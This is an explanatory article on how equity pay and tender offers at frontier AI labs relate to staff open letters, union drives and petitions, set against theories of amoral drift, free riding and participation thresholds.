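# Financial incentives and collective advocacy by staff at frontier AI labs

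## Frontier labs, pay in shares, and staff campaigns since 2018

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta. Since 2018 employees of these companies have repeatedly acted together to change what their employers or governments do. They have signed open letters, walked out, threatened to resign, joined court briefs, tried to form a union and given money to political groups. Many also own a small part of the company they are trying to influence, which raises the question of how far money explains their behaviour.

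The category "frontier lab staff" is hard to define precisely. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists signatories of a July 2026 staff petition from start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories, as well as from the four large companies. Most Google employees do not build frontier models, yet several of the largest campaigns drew participants from its whole workforce.

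Researchers at these labs are harder to replace than most technology workers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that the labs need highly specialised scientists to keep improving their models, and that the best are very scarce. Competition for them in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees at DeepMind's London office told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that the company worries about people leaving and has had no layoffs in years. This leverage is unusual even within AI, where a contractor who does piecework online has far less power over an employer than a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning.

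Many of these researchers also joined for a stated purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and Curi writes that several of the labs began as idealistic research groups with a scientific culture that prized openness. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, wrote afterwards in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's mission "has been central to our lives". They asked its oversight bodies to protect open debate among their former colleagues.

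### Pay in shares

Staff at a frontier lab usually receive part of their pay as equity. This can mean shares, options (the right to buy shares later at a price set in advance) or units that pay out a portion of the company's profits. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages, commonly over four years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks that top researchers enjoy.

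The equity's value depends on the company's valuation, which is the total price of all its shares. For a publicly listed company, whose shares trade on an exchange, the stock market sets that price every trading day. A private company has no such market, so its valuation comes from its latest deal with investors. If they pay $1 billion for 1 per cent of the shares, they value the whole company at $100 billion.

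Suppose this private lab has one billion shares, so each is worth $100. It grants a new researcher 8,000 shares, worth $800,000, which vest in equal parts over four years. After two years she owns 4,000 of them. New investors now value the lab at $300 billion. Assuming for simplicity that the number of shares has not changed, each is worth $300. She holds $1.2 million in vested shares and would lose another $1.2 million in unvested shares if she resigned today.

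None of this is cash yet. A private company may occasionally arrange a tender offer, in which staff can sell some of their shares at a set price. If the researcher sells 1,000 shares at $300, she receives $300,000 before tax and keeps her remaining shares. A public listing would let her sell whenever she liked, usually after a waiting period of some months. But if the valuation fell to $50 billion before she had sold anything, her whole grant would be worth $400,000, half its value on the day she joined.

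Financial incentives also differ by type of employer. Google DeepMind staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. These trade daily, and their price depends on advertising and much else besides AI. OpenAI and Anthropic grew large as private companies. Their value rested almost entirely on their AI models, and their staff relied on tender offers to turn shares into cash.

### Forms of collective action

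Collective action is any coordinated act by staff to change what a company or a government does. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (Kapoor, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a study of 29 people who had organised colleagues at American technology workplaces, uses a similarly broad definition. It includes petitions, walkouts, other stoppages and attempts to form a union, as long as the aim is to affect a company policy or decision. It treats whistleblowing separately because a whistleblower bears the risk alone instead of sharing it with a group. The distinction can be unclear. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, he acted individually, but Curi reports that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

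The most direct form of pressure is a threat of mass resignation, which works only if the company believes that the staff would leave and that it could not replace them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees made this threat in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

Signing an open letter is a much less demanding way to take part. Staff sign a demand and publish it, or send it to management and let the press find it. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* covered a June 2024 letter accusing AI companies of retaliating against people who speak out about safety. Military use has been another frequent subject. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported the start of a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google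 and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* covered its growth. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) describes a separate appeal to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Letters can also concern the signers' own jobs. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported that union leaders delivered the petition to Pichai in July 2026 while more than 100 employees rallied outside.

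Staff can petition government officials, who can bind every company at once, whereas a chief executive can bind only one. "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, asked the US government to support the tools that a slowdown in AI development would need. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google employees also supported Anthropic's suit against the US Department of Defense by filing an amicus brief, in which people who are not parties to a lawsuit offer the judge their views on it.

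A union drive seeks something more lasting, a legal right to bargain with the employer. Such drives are rare in this line of work. Only 3.7 per cent of American workers in computing and mathematical occupations belong to unions, against 10 per cent in other industries, and Steinhorn attributes the gap partly to good pay and stock options. At DeepMind in London, two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union, wrote to ask for recognition, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that no vote had yet taken place. Later that month the company declined to recognise them voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks left staff dissatisfied, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles such disputes,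 to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) notes that the law would require the company to respect the result. By 1 December Steinhorn expected a vote soon.

Pooled political giving means that staff give money to support the same candidates or causes. In the United States they often do this through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it operates independently of candidates.

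Some staff pressure stays inside the company. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. Curi reports that the president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. According to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), dozens of DeepMind staff joined an internal discussion of a contract clause that bars them from disparaging the company.

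### The main episodes, 2018 to 2026

The counts for the first two episodes come from *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a survey of campaigns between 2013 and 2019. The counts for Pacing the Frontier come from SiliconANGLE on the day of publication and from the programmer Simon Willison a few days later.

| Date | What staff did | Participants | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
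| April 2018 | Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project | 3,000 | Belfield |
| November 2018 | Google staff held a one-day walkout over sexual harassment and misconduct | 20,000, including contractors | Belfield |
| November 2023 | OpenAI staff threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Altman | More than 700 of about 770 | Press reports at the time |
| June 2024 | Mostly current and former OpenAI staff signed a letter on retaliation and the right to warn the public | 13 | The Verge |
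| February–March 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff signed "We Will Not Be Divided", on limits to military use | More than 200 at first, later nearly 1,000 | Axios; TechRadar |
| March 2026 | OpenAI and Google staff filed a court brief supporting Anthropic | More than 30 | Press reports at the time |
| April 2026 | Google AI researchers signed a letter against classified military work | Hundreds | Bloomberg |
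| May 2026 onwards | DeepMind staff in London sought union recognition | About 1,000 or 1,200 covered | Bot Mutiny; Steinhorn |
| July 2026 | Google workers petitioned for protection against layoffs | 4,500 | ABC7 San Francisco |
| July 2026 | Staff of several labs signed Pacing the Frontier | 1,134 on 28 July, later 1,324 | SiliconANGLE; Willison |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The union figure is the number of people a union would represent, some of whom may oppose it. The 20,000 people who walked out of Google gave up part of a working day, while signing takes a minute. The table has no row for political donations because donors give separately and sign no common list.

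### Rival explanations and a test

The simplest explanation for any of these acts is that staff own equity. People who own shares gain when the price rises, so they have a reason to support whatever raises it and to resist whatever could lower it or delay their chance to sell. Their financial interest also includes salary, job security and the pay they could get elsewhere.

Belfield takes the term "bargaining power" from labour economics, where it means the ability to impose losses on the other side for refusing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. It is a different sort of explanation because it can account for why employees dare to act and why managers give way, but not for what the employees want. Researchers who are hard to replace could use it to demand higher pay or to stop a weapons contract. Belfield cites earlier work by the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff,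 who described unions as having two faces, one that uses monopoly power to raise wages and another that gives workers a voice in how the firm behaves.

Loyalty to founders might also lead many staff to join a campaign, especially where they see a leader and the company's purpose as inseparable. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff at Anthropic are more "Dario-pilled", or devoted to chief executive Dario Amodei, than those at other labs. This anonymous opinion from a rival company is weak evidence about Anthropic, but it shows that the explanation circulates within the industry.

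Under peer pressure, a person with no devotion to anyone may sign because most of the team has signed and a missing name would be awkward, or stay silent because nobody else has moved. Social identity, the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group, is a more internal influence. Some researchers may refuse military work because they think a responsible scientist does not do it. Belfield describes AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what it should achieve. He attributes the successes of the campaigns up to 2019 to that shared culture and high bargaining power.

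The remaining possibility is that participants sign warnings about risk because they believe them. When Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that its staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Fortune (2026) reported in September.

One person can have several of these motives at once, and they often lead to the same act. The 4,500 Google workers who asked for protection against layoffs were defending their own income, but concern for colleagues would also explain their petition. An act is therefore evidence of a motive other than money only when it goes against the participants' financial interest, because someone who cared only about money would not have taken part.

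The test depends on how much money participants could expect to lose, which may be very little. If Google turns down a defence contract, it loses revenue, but the loss to one employee with some Alphabet shares may be too small to notice. Someone who signs a petition that will probably change nothing can also expect to lose little, even if meeting the demand would be expensive. Sometimes people disagree about which outcome would benefit staff financially. Regulation, for example, may slow a lab's growth, or it may burden the lab's competitors more. Curi reports that companies which regard some regulation as inevitable have turned to shaping the rules in their favour. When an act clearly costs participants money, the test shows that something besides money moved them, but not whether it was loyalty, pressure from colleagues, identity or belief.

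Public lists of signatories cannot settle the matter, because they record who signed but not why. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives signed Pacing the Frontier alongside ordinary employees, and the two groups can have very different shareholdings and reasons for signing. Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394, but that figure does not show how many others read the petition and declined, or how many never saw it. Interviews provide better evidence of motives, but people tend to give reasons that reflect well on them, and the organisers who agree to talk are probably more committed than colleagues who only signed.

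## What owning shares gives staff a reason to want

How strongly shares affect what an employee wants depends on the size of her holding, how much of her wealth it makes up, and how much one company decision can move the share price.

### Large grants and concentrated wealth

Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that OpenAI's stock pay for 2025 averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees. The total was about $6 billion. Salaries for many roles start at just over $200,000, so the average grant was worth several times a starting salary. Unlike these employees, Altman owns no shares in OpenAI.

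OpenAI pays its staff more in stock than any large technology start-up before it. Calcalist's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity* gives comparisons from Equilar, a pay-data company. After adjusting for inflation, OpenAI's figure is seven times what Google gave its employees before its 2004 stock market listing. It is 18 times the average at other large technology companies in the year before they listed. Fore puts OpenAI's stock pay at 46.2 per cent of its revenue. Calcalist gives nearly the same percentage but describes it as salaries and benefits, and compares it with 15 per cent at Google and 6 per cent at Facebook before their listings.

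An average of this kind is a poor guide to what the typical employee holds, since a few very large grants can make it much higher. But even a grant that is modest by these standards can make up most of a person's wealth. For example, an engineer who earns $250,000 a year and has $5 million in vested shares and $500,000 in other savings has about 91 per cent of her wealth in the company that also pays her salary. If the share price falls by a fifth, she loses $1 million, or four years' pay. An outside investor with 1 per cent of a portfolio in the same company would lose 0.2 per cent of that portfolio.

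A successful new model could make an employee who owns shares in her lab much richer, while a long pause in training, a law that restricts sales or a boardroom dispute that frightens investors could cost her years of pay. But her financial interest is in her own company's share price rather than in AI development generally, so a rule that slowed every lab equally might cost her much less than if her employer stopped alone.

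### OpenAI's share sales

OpenAI has arranged several tender offers since the start of 2024. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), the venture capital firm Thrive Capital led one that closed in February 2024. OpenAI had planned that sale for 2023, the year of the staff revolt.

The next buyer was SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, in December 2024. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) describes the terms. SoftBank offered $210 a share, valuing the company at $157 billion, and agreed to spend up to $1.6 billion. Only people who had received their stock more than two years earlier could sell, and about 400 current and former employees qualified. OpenAI employed more than 2,000 people at the time, so most of the staff could not take part. Each participant could sell up to $10 million. If too many people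 wanted to sell, current employees would go first, and former employees could count on selling only $2 million each.

These terms were more generous to former staff than OpenAI's earlier rules, which had made it harder for them to take part and penalised those who joined competitors. OpenAI loosened the rules after criticism. An employee at a private lab thus depends on the company both for shares and for permission to sell them.

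The sale in October 2025 was about four times as large. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025) reported that current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors including Thrive, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The deal valued OpenAI at $500 billion, up from $300 billion earlier that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that more than 600 people sold shares and that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, three times the old limit. Together, those 75 received roughly $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the others averaged about $8 million each.

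In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares itself. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* puts the purchase at about $7 billion and the company's valuation at $852 billion, almost ten times its valuation in February 2024. The share price rose by less because the company issued new shares in the meantime, but an employee who kept her shares for those two and a half years still did far better than one who sold early.

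### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic staff no longer need a tender offer. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The offering closed on 20 November with 1.127 billion shares sold, nearly all of them newly issued (Anthropic, 2026).

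The company's prospectus, which describes the offering to investors, also shows how much equity its staff hold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that it lists about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion tied to restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest over time. At $83 each, these shares are worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September.

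That average needs some correction. Staff must pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, which takes only about $5 billion off the total. Some of the equity has not vested, and the earliest employees hold much more than recent ones. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites outside estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. These estimates come from a model, not ownership records. By either measure, many people at Anthropic have more at stake in the share price than they could earn in salary over a career.

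Those fortunes also shrank on the first day of trading, when the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The fall reduced the value of all staff options and stock units by about $40 billion, an average of $7.6 million per employee. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell only 10 per cent of their shares that day.

A listed company's share price responds at once to news about growth. Dina gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure for a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth then slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Investors were already asking whether the pace would last. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that Anthropic must grow into "a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything".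 He named AI regulation and competition from Chinese companies among the things that could decide its future. If the company delays a model, or a law requires it to, everyone at the company who holds shares can now see what the delay costs them.

OpenAI has not yet listed. In June 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported its first formal step, a filing with the US regulator that is not yet public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a staff meeting in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027, if not sooner. In November, Brockman said he expected it to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Its employees therefore have a financial reason to avoid anything that might delay the expected listing.

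### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that holdings like these can defeat a company's social mission. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why well-intentioned public companies become less so over time.

Hart and Zingales argue that a company should serve its shareholders' overall welfare, including their wish for clean air, and not just the market value of their shares. They reject the view, associated with Milton Friedman, that a company should pursue only profit and leave social problems to government. Their reasons are that governments cannot regulate every harm perfectly and that it is often cheaper to avoid a harm, such as coal smoke, than to repair it afterwards.

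Shareholders who care about social damage may still sell to a bidder who plans to run the company in a more profitable but "dirty" way. Each shareholder considers the price, the damage and the chance that her shares will decide the outcome. Suppose she would gain $1,000 by selling, but would give up $5,000 to prevent the damage if the choice were hers alone. As sole owner, she would refuse the offer. But if her shares have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, preventing the damage is worth only 50 cents in her decision, so she sells. Thousands of others reason the same way, and the bidder wins even if most of them would have preferred a clean company.

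Managers who foresee this adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep the bidder away. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximize the share price, which Hart and Zingales think is wrong. They call the result "amoral drift". They propose moving power away from shareholders through a commitment written into the company's charter, special shares with extra votes, or a board like a charitable foundation's that shareholders cannot remove.

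OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted protections of this type. At OpenAI, a non-profit's board controlled the business, and investors agreed to limits on their profits. Anthropic became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no ordinary stake in the company's profits but would eventually elect three of its five directors.

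The Harvard chapter argues that these measures guarded against the wrong people. A private lab doesn't have many scattered shareholders who could accept a takeover bid, but it does have what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold equity and could cripple the lab by leaving. Microsoft was one at OpenAI, where it supplied computing power and had a claim on future profits. The researchers were too, because the company could not replace them.

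An employee who receives only a salary usually has reason to resist a single-minded pursuit of profit, since companies often pursue it through low wages and layoffs. She also prefers a stable employer to one that takes large risks. Shares bring her interests closer to an investor's because she gains a lot if a risky strategy succeeds. In most companies, the fear of low pay or dismissal would still restrain her. The chapter argues that AI researchers lack that fear because another lab would hire them at once, so they are as interested in profit as a shareholder and much more powerful.

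The chapter's main example is the 2023 threat by OpenAI's staff to resign, which served their financial interest because Altman's firing had endangered the price and sale of their shares. But the chapter says that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside the company. It infers the staff's motives from how much equity they had and how seldom they had been able to sell it. This shows that they had a financial reason to act, but not that they acted for that reason.

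It also wrongly describes a rise in OpenAI's valuation from $29 billion to $80 billion as an increase of "nearly 300%". The increase is about 176 per cent. The new value is 276 per cent of the old one, which may explain the error. With Bloomberg's figure of $86 billion, the rise would be about 197 per cent. Staff still nearly tripled their money on paper, so the correction does little to weaken the argument.

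A more serious objection to the claim that equity makes staff want more risk is that it fits a new employee whose options are worth little unless the price rises, but not Anthropic's long-serving staff. An option to buy at $2.91 is worth about $80 when the share trades at $83. If the share price halves, the option falls to less than $39, a loss of 52 per cent. These staff already have a fortune to protect and might well oppose a reckless commercial bet. But they would be protecting the share price, which a long pause for safety could threaten as much as recklessness.

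In Hart and Zingales's theory, people ignore social harm when they do not feel responsible for it. A researcher who trains the model has less reason to feel that way than a shareholder with one vote in a million, so the theory could equally predict that staff would insist on safety when distant investors would not.

### Ways to change what the shares reward

If equity creates the problem, a lab could change what the equity rewards. The Harvard chapter considers performance share units, which deliver more or fewer shares after a set period, usually three years, depending on whether the company met its goals. Companies have already tied executives' pay to targets such as lower carbon emissions. A lab might promise a researcher 8,000 shares, but deliver 12,000 if the lab met its safety goals and 4,000 if it had a serious accident.

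Safety is hard to measure, and whoever decided whether the goals had been met would control a large part of everybody's pay. The chapter suggests giving this power to an outside evaluator similar to Anthropic's trust rather than to a board, since the scheme exists partly because boards may drift. The timing problem is harder to fix. A biased model or a copyright violation may come to light within three years, but a danger that took a decade to appear would come long after the researcher had received her shares. Few people would accept a job that made them wait that long for their pay.

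Another approach is to borrow money and pay staff in cash. The chapter describes two kinds of debt that scholars have proposed for companies with a social mission. A lab would not have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it met its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" pays low interest and turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. If staff own 20 per cent of a company and the conversion increases the number of shares by a quarter, their stake falls to 16 per cent. Anyone with equity would therefore have a reason to hesitate before pressing the board to abandon the mission.

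Both depend on lenders who will accept poor returns for the sake of a cause. Finding enough of them is difficult, because replacing OpenAI's stock pay for 2025 alone would have taken about $6 billion. According to the chapter, private start-ups cannot raise money from ordinary savers, some of whom might accept such returns. Anthropic now can, but its listing also exposes it to the dispersed shareholders described in Hart and Zingales's original theory, in addition to its equity-owning staff.

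The chapter acknowledges that no such device works unless people already care about the mission. Employees who doubt the warnings about AI can join a company with fewer rules and higher pay, and investors who share those doubts can fund it. The chapter concludes that citizens who take the threat seriously should not leave private companies to deal with it.

### Whether selling loosens the tie

If owning shares gives staff a reason to want the company to succeed commercially, selling some should weaken that reason. Someone who already has $30 million in the bank can afford to lose both her remaining shares and her job. On this view, the October 2025 sale left some OpenAI employees financially free to say what they liked.

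The limits on each sale weaken the effect. A person with $100 million in vested shares who sold the maximum of $30 million still had $70 million in the company. People who had held their stock for less than two years could not sell any of it, and new grants keep replacing what others sell. At Anthropic, anyone who sold the permitted 10% on the first day kept the other 90%.

Staff also chose to keep shares they could have sold. Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025) reports that OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion in October 2025, but employees used only about two-thirds of this. People inside the company took the low participation as a sign of confidence. Tax and plans to give shares away may also have played a part, but an employee who declines to sell at a $500 billion valuation is in effect betting on a higher one. That bet paid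 off when the valuation reached $852 billion. The staff most optimistic about the company's growth probably also remained the most exposed to it.

A proper test would compare what staff did before and after selling their shares. If sellers became more likely than similar colleagues to sign a petition that could reduce the company's value, that would be evidence that equity had held them back. Outsiders can't run this test because the company's records of who sold are private. Even with those records, it would be hard to tell whether selling made people more willing to speak out, because those already planning to leave or speak out might sell first.

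### Google staff and a more diversified company

A single decision about AI has less effect on the value of Google employees' shares than on the value of shares held by staff at a specialised lab. If Google turned down a military contract and Alphabet's price fell by 0.1 per cent, an employee with $500,000 in Alphabet shares would lose $500. If a specialised lab refused a similar contract and its valuation fell by 2 per cent, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000, and so would have a much stronger financial reason to stay quiet.

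The record since 2018 is partly consistent with this. Google staff started the campaign against Project Maven and have repeatedly opposed military uses of AI since, and even their successes did little to lower the value of their shares. But OpenAI employees signed the February 2026 letter on military limits alongside them, and hundreds later signed Pacing the Frontier, although a slowdown would have been against their interest as shareholders. Having a lot of money tied to one lab's valuation therefore does not prevent all dissent.

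Google also differs from the specialised labs in ways unrelated to equity. It is much larger and older, so it has more people available to sign and a longer tradition of internal protest. Its employees can also gain or lose from how other labs perform. Dina reports that Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, and that Alphabet's shares rose 4.1 per cent before trading opened on the day Anthropic listed, when the whole market was also rising. A Google employee who signed the court brief supporting Anthropic therefore had a small indirect stake in the company, although for most people it would have been too small to matter.

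### Stock options and whistleblowing in other industries

Research on ordinary listed companies more directly addresses whether equity keeps staff quiet. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, examines stock options for employees below the top executives at American companies that had misreported their finances. These employees often see evidence of false accounts before any outsider does.

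Such an employee stands to lose money by reporting the fraud. Exposure usually drives down the share price, and options become worthless if it falls below the price at which the holder can buy. Call and his colleagues found that companies granted ordinary employees more options while misreporting. Among these companies, those that gave larger grants were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. Both findings fit the idea that options discourage people from speaking out, and the first suggests that some managers may use them for that purpose.

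The study shows an association, and other explanations are possible. A company that inflates its profits may look like a fast-growing one, and fast-growing companies tend to give more options anyway. The outcome is also hard to observe, because the data leave out any fraud that no employee reports and no regulator discovers.

The result may not fully apply to frontier labs. False accounting is illegal, and its exposure reliably hurts the share price. A warning that a model may be dangerous often concerns a risk that experts dispute and no law forbids, so investors may ignore it. The study also concerns whistleblowers, who lack the protection that a group gives to people who sign a petition. The narrower finding that options can affect the behaviour of ordinary employees, not only executives with large holdings, carries over best. Ordinary employees' holdings are much larger at the labs than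 at a normal company.

### Cash pay for risk evaluators

The conflict of interest is strongest for employees who test new models for danger and advise on whether to release them. They usually receive equity like everyone else. If they report a serious problem, the company may delay or cancel the model, and their shares may lose value. Some critics of the labs therefore propose paying risk evaluators entirely in cash, as much as their colleagues earn in salary and shares combined.

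One reply is that equity makes an evaluator's objection more convincing. An objection that could cost her millions is a costly signal, an act people believe because it would be too expensive for someone insincere. Colleagues and executives might dismiss a warning from somebody with nothing to lose, but would find it harder to ignore one from a fellow shareholder. A social version of the reply is that evaluators paid on the same terms as everyone else remain part of the team, and the team is more likely to accept a painful decision from one of its own.

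In an invented example, evaluators examine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Evaluators with equity object only when they are very sure, so they object to 40 per cent of the dangerous models and 1 per cent of the safe ones. Evaluators paid in cash object to 80 per cent of the dangerous models, but also to 10 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Evaluators with equity | Evaluators with cash pay |
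|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models they object to | 40 | 80 |
| Dangerous models they let through | 60 | 20 |
| Safe models they object to | 9 | 90 |
| Chance that an objection is correct | 82% | 47% |

An objection from an equity holder is much more reliable than one from an evaluator paid in cash, so the argument about signals is correct but incomplete. Equity holders also let through three times as many dangerous models, so their silence is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Stronger signals would help if companies hear plenty of warnings and disregard them, but cash pay would help more if evaluators are talking themselves out of giving warnings. They may do this without being dishonest, since a person with millions at stake can sincerely come to judge a doubtful result as acceptable.

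Supporters of cash pay add that a well-run company should not need the signal, because it would decide in advance which test results require it to stop and then act on them regardless of what the report cost its writer. Defenders of equity answer that no lab yet works this way, and that people have to make decisions under existing arrangements. The signal is also weaker when the evaluator is known to be indifferent to money, though her indifference may itself give her some credibility.

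Replacing stock with cash would be affordable for a small group. If OpenAI had 50 evaluators and replaced $1.5 million of stock for each, it would spend $75 million, a little over 1 per cent of its stock pay for 2025. It is less clear who should be in the group. Senior executives usually make the final decision about a release, and paying an evaluator in cash removes her own conflict of interest but not that of the executives with large holdings she reports to. Extending the rule to all technical staff would reduce conflicts of interest more fully but could cost billions of dollars a year.

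An evaluator paid in cash still depends on her employer for her salary and still needs a good reputation with her managers. She may also have unselfish reasons to prefer shares, such as giving a large sum to charity or paying for her own research after she leaves. And if a lab offered evaluators cash worth less than its stock grants, it would push talented people towards the teams that build more capable models.

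Other proposals would keep a large reward but tie it to a different result. A lab could issue "windfall" equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and widely beneficial, or offer a prize to evaluators whose warnings later prove correct. Both would reward accuracy more directly than ordinary shares do. But as with safety-linked stock, an evaluator may have to wait many years for proof and needs an income in the meantime.

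## Why an individual signs or stays silent

People who share a financial interest do not automatically act on it together. If a proposed law would cost every employee of a lab money, each might want a campaign against it but leave the campaigning to others. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about groups in general in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

### The free-rider calculation

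Olson pointed out that a successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing. In a large group, one person's contribution rarely decides the result. A member who cares only about her own gain will therefore do nothing, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody campaigns, which is known as the free-rider problem. Hart and Zingales's shareholder is in the same position when she sells to a "dirty" bidder because her few shares will not decide the outcome.

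Olson thought that small groups could sometimes escape the problem, because one member might gain enough to pay for the whole effort herself. Large groups need what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person takes part. One example is legal help that a union gives only to its members.

In a hypothetical case, an employee holds $4 million in her lab's shares, half of them unvested. Her colleagues are petitioning for a safety policy that would cut the share price by 10 per cent, costing her $400,000. If her signature raises the chance of the policy by 1 in 10,000, her expected loss from the lower share price is $40. If there is also a 1 per cent risk that the company dismisses her for signing and she forfeits her unvested shares, her expected loss from retaliation is $20,000, or 500 times as much. Even that may understate the effect of retaliation,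 since someone with most of her wealth in one company would probably pay more than $20,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of losing $2 million.

Small social rewards can easily outweigh $40. She might sign because a friend asked her to, or because refusing a colleague in person is awkward. Such rewards are much less likely to outweigh $20,000, so fear of retaliation can keep people quiet when fear of a lower share price would not.

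The same arithmetic weakens a purely financial explanation of petitions that would raise the share price. An employee who signs a petition against the policy gains an expected $40, but she would get almost all the benefit of her colleagues' signatures without signing. Equity can explain which outcome staff hope for, but explaining why they act also requires something that affects each person separately, such as a manager who notices whose name is missing.

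When nobody fears retaliation, a signature against one's financial interest is weak evidence that the signer feels strongly, because their motive had to outweigh only $40.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and it would be far too low for some people. If a famous scientist's support raised the chance of the policy by 1 in 20, signing would cost him an expected $20,000 on the same shareholding. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes planning a campaign around this difference in influence. He was a research scientist who opposed Google's sale of AI to the Pentagon and to immigration authorities. He judged that the company would not care if 100 research engineers resigned but might care about 10 people who were hard to replace, and he then concentrated on one, the chief scientist, Jeff Dean. People with that much influence cannot tell themselves that their support makes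 no difference, but they usually own more shares and so have more to lose.

### Participation thresholds

The risk of retaliation depends on how many other people sign. If the invented lab dismissed five signatories at random, however long the list was, each signatory's risk of dismissal would fall as more people signed.

| People who sign, including her | Her chance of dismissal | Expected loss of unvested shares |
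|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | $200,000 |
| 500 | 1% | $20,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | $2,000 |

If acting on her conscience is worth $25,000 to her, she will sign once 400 others have. That number is her participation threshold, which Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines as the point at which the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs. Thresholds vary with circumstances as well as opinions. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured teachers. Kapoor and colleagues found that, among the technology workers they interviewed, contractors and people who needed their jobs to keep a work visa felt the risks of organising more intensely.

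Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If somebody whose threshold is 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one participant. Although the two crowds are almost identical, Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

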